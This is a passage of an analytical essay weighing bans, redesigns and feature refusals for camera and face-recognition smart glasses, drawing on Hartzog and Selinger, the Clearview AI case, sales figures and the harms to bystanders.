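Hartzog and Selinger make the best-developed argument for prohibiting a surveillance technology outright, but it concerns face recognition, and they don't propose banning camera glasses in the works cited here. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they compare face recognition to the Trojan horse, because people let it in for its convenience and governments can then use it to control them. In an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog said faces are different because people can't easily hide them, others can see them from far away, and databases of names and faces, such as driving licence records, already exist.

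A later paper, Hartzog's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, extends the case to harmless uses, arguing that they get people used to the dangerous ones and that only a ban will work. Stark (2019) reaches much the same conclusion by comparing face recognition to plutonium, a material so hazardous that society should allow almost no practical uses of it.

Critics reply that a ban would give up real benefits. Common Dreams (2021) reported that Jerry Nadler, then chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, had signalled he wouldn't favour a full ban, because he saw face recognition as a potentially important tool against crime. A critic quoted in *Law Enforcement’s Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras* called it "too blunt" to write tools off because someone might misuse them. Selinger and Hartzog themselves acknowledged, in a 2019 article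 reprinted by Almendron, that the United States has banned very few technologies apart from clearly malicious ones such as spyware.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that harmless uses will lead to dangerous ones, because it is a prediction. Millions of people now unlock their phones with their faces, but more than 70 groups still opposed NameTag, and Meta withdrew the code. A ban on harmless uses would also stop a blind woman from using the glasses to identify her friends, even though other rules might prevent the dangerous uses.

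Much of *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) doesn't apply to the glasses, because a camera without a gallery of known faces can't name anyone, and because the paper is about police, who can arrest the people they identify. Its argument supports refusing face recognition on the glasses much better than it supports a full halt. Someone who wants a full halt could still adapt the reasoning and claim that ordinary camera glasses prepare the public for glasses that name people. No country has tested an outright ban. TechRadar's *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?* noted in August that none existed, and the restrictions that The Express Tribune listed in November were all narrower.

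### Whether others will build it anyway

People inside companies often reply that refusing is pointless because a rival will build the product. This happened with face recognition. Facebook and Google each developed a tool that could identify a stranger from a photo and held it back, according to New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill's account in Fast Company Middle East. Clearview then built one. By 2023 it planned to connect a database of 30 billion faces to a $999 pair of Vuzix glasses that could identify someone up to 10 feet away, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI shares more details on its AR facial recognition glasses*. The two Harvard students needed only a $300 pair of Ray-Bans and a face search engine that costs $30 a month, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*.

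Rivals did eventually build such tools, but the refusals may still have changed the outcome. Google made its decision public in 2011, and the public learned of Clearview in January 2020. Weaker software explains some of those nine years, so the refusals weren't the only cause of the delay. But if Google had released its tool to the public as soon as it worked, far more people than Clearview's police customers would probably have been able to identify strangers.

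The refusals probably also affected norms. *Privacy Nicks* describes how Clearview shocked people, how Facebook and Twitter ordered it to stop, and how Canada's privacy commissioner called its activities illegal. Clearview also stopped serving customers outside government. Facebook could hardly have objected if it had been selling the same service itself.

A firm with no product to protect also has less reason to fight regulation. Hartzog and Selinger quote the privacy lawyer Alvaro Bedoya, who thought companies resisted rules in American talks on face recognition because they had a financial interest in a "law-free zone". But a company can change its mind. In 2021 Meta's Andrew Bosworth told staff that access to a face recognition feature was "a debate we need to have with the public", according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*. Code for the feature was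 in Meta's app by January 2026, before any such debate.

For the glasses themselves, the effect of one firm's refusal depends on two numbers. Let d be the share of its customers who would buy a rival's pair instead, and r the harm that a rival's pair does compared with the firm's own. Refusing reduces harm only if:

d × r < 1

Meta shipped at least 3.4 million of the 4.2 million AI glasses in the first half of 2026. If it had withdrawn and three-quarters of its buyers had switched to rival glasses, total shipments would have been about 850,000 lower, a fall of 20%. Total harm to bystanders would also have been lower, unless each rival pair did over a third more harm than a Meta pair. To claim that its withdrawal would increase harm, Meta would need evidence about its rivals' glasses, which the Dutch tests can't provide because they don't name brands.

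For a single engineer whom the company can easily replace, d is close to 1, but that doesn't make it right to do the work. A thief who takes a wallet lying in the street can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken it.

### Careful makers, phones and kitchen knives

Defenders also warn that a ban would remove the careful makers first. Meta and Samsung have offices and shops that a regulator can inspect, while an anonymous seller of spy glasses has neither. A ban would therefore do the least to stop men who film women for money, because they have the strongest motive to find an illegal pair. It would reduce casual filming much more, because few holidaymakers would buy a banned product to photograph a beach. Whether this objection succeeds depends on which group does more harm overall, and nobody has measured that.

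Ambrose adds that anyone who wanted to misuse a camera could livestream from a phone all day, without a warning light. But if a phone did everything just as well, wearers would lose little from a ban. To argue that wearers gain a lot from the glasses and voyeurs gain nothing, defenders have to separate the advantages. The glasses leave the hands free, which helps Hughes, and they hide the filming, which helps a voyeur. An obvious light would remove most of the voyeur's advantage and keep Hughes's. The comparison with phones is therefore a better argument for a redesign than for selling the current models.

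The last reply is that if some people's misuse justified banning a general tool, it would also justify banning kitchen knives. Legislators already avoid this problem by banning particular designs. Britain outlawed the sale of flick knives in 1959 and left kitchen knives on sale, because a blade that springs out of a closed handle helps an attacker more than a cook. A legislature could likewise ban cameras that pass for ordinary glasses and show no clear sign of filming, and allow the rest. The reply is sound against a full halt but has little force against halting the glasses in their current form.

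### Four products, four verdicts

The tests give different answers for different products, and the five premises of the case for a halt help to explain why.

| Product | Decision | Premise that settles it | Weighting that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display glasses without a camera | Sale | The second fails, because the glasses can't film anyone | Treating overheard speech as seriously as pictures would rule out stored transcripts |
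| Glasses that capture only on command, with a light nobody can defeat | Sale with rules on use | The third mostly fails, because bystanders can notice, and so does the fourth | Requiring consent as well as notice would mean a halt |
| Always-on glasses | Feature refusal | The third and fourth hold, because bystanders can't avoid a constant camera or check what it keeps | Great weight on memory loss would allow a limited exception |
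| Glasses that name any stranger | Feature refusal, with a law behind it | The fourth holds, because the harm comes from the function itself | Only extreme weight on the wearer's freedom |

The camera-free display passes easily. It is also the safest design against later updates, because software cannot add a camera. The remaining risk is the microphone, since an update could make the glasses start saving the captions.

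No pair on sale is known to fit the description of the second product. At most one of the six pairs in the Dutch tests comes close, and its light would also have to come on when the assistant takes pictures. Until a maker meets these conditions, existing models should be halted in their current form.

Even a perfect light wouldn't give everyone time to turn away from a photo. Someone who thinks bystanders must be able to refuse would still oppose selling the glasses, but would then have to explain why people may photograph a crowd with their phones. The redesign would also take time to help, because if owners keep a pair for four years, some glasses with the old light will stay in use until four years after the last pair is sold.

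Whether to halt, redesign or release always-on glasses depends mostly on what they keep. A blind wearer might want continuous descriptions as she walks through a station, and glasses that deleted every picture and description within seconds would be much closer to the second product. Super-sensing glasses would have to keep a record, which might help people with memory loss. The evidence for that is thin, but a trial in their own homes, with the agreement of the people they live with, would improve it with little harm to strangers.

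Glasses that name strangers fail all four tests. They enable serious harm, they work only if the gallery includes people who never agreed to be in it, and nobody can change their face afterwards. They also fail on proportionality, because a gallery of friends who have each agreed to be included would give blind people what Bosworth says they want. Giving more weight to the benefit for blind people therefore doesn't justify the product. To justify it, a decision-maker would have to value a wearer's freedom to learn any name above almost everything else. Hartzog and Selinger would presumably reject the gallery of friends as well.

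### How reviews of the glasses go wrong

A product team can apply all four tests and still reach the wrong answer, most easily by judging only the features available at launch. Reviewers should list what the camera, microphone and processor could do with different software, then identify what prevents each of those uses. Leaving out the hardware a use requires is a much stronger safeguard than a privacy policy, and a law that covers updates is somewhere in between.

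Reviewers also tend to consider only users. Star ratings, returns and satisfaction surveys come from people who bought the glasses. Even a privacy feature can overlook bystanders. Ambrose cites a recent Apple patent filing for a sound or vibration to signal recording in place of a light. A vibration could warn a wearer that malware had switched on her camera, but the man at the next table wouldn't feel it. A team that tests a product with 50 wearers should also interview people who sat near them.

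An indicator light can alert bystanders to a camera, but it doesn't mean they have consented to it. A toddler in a playground can't consent at all. A woman on a train who sees the light opposite her may stay in her seat because the carriage is full and her stop is 20 minutes away. She has consented only if she could have refused without much trouble.

Finally, the team should estimate the harm from all the pairs the company hopes to sell, because reviewers may otherwise consider one pair at a time. Four minutes of filming a day is harmless in most homes. But if seven million owners each filmed that much, they would produce about 467,000 hours of footage a day and harm far more bystanders than a test with 50 wearers could reveal.
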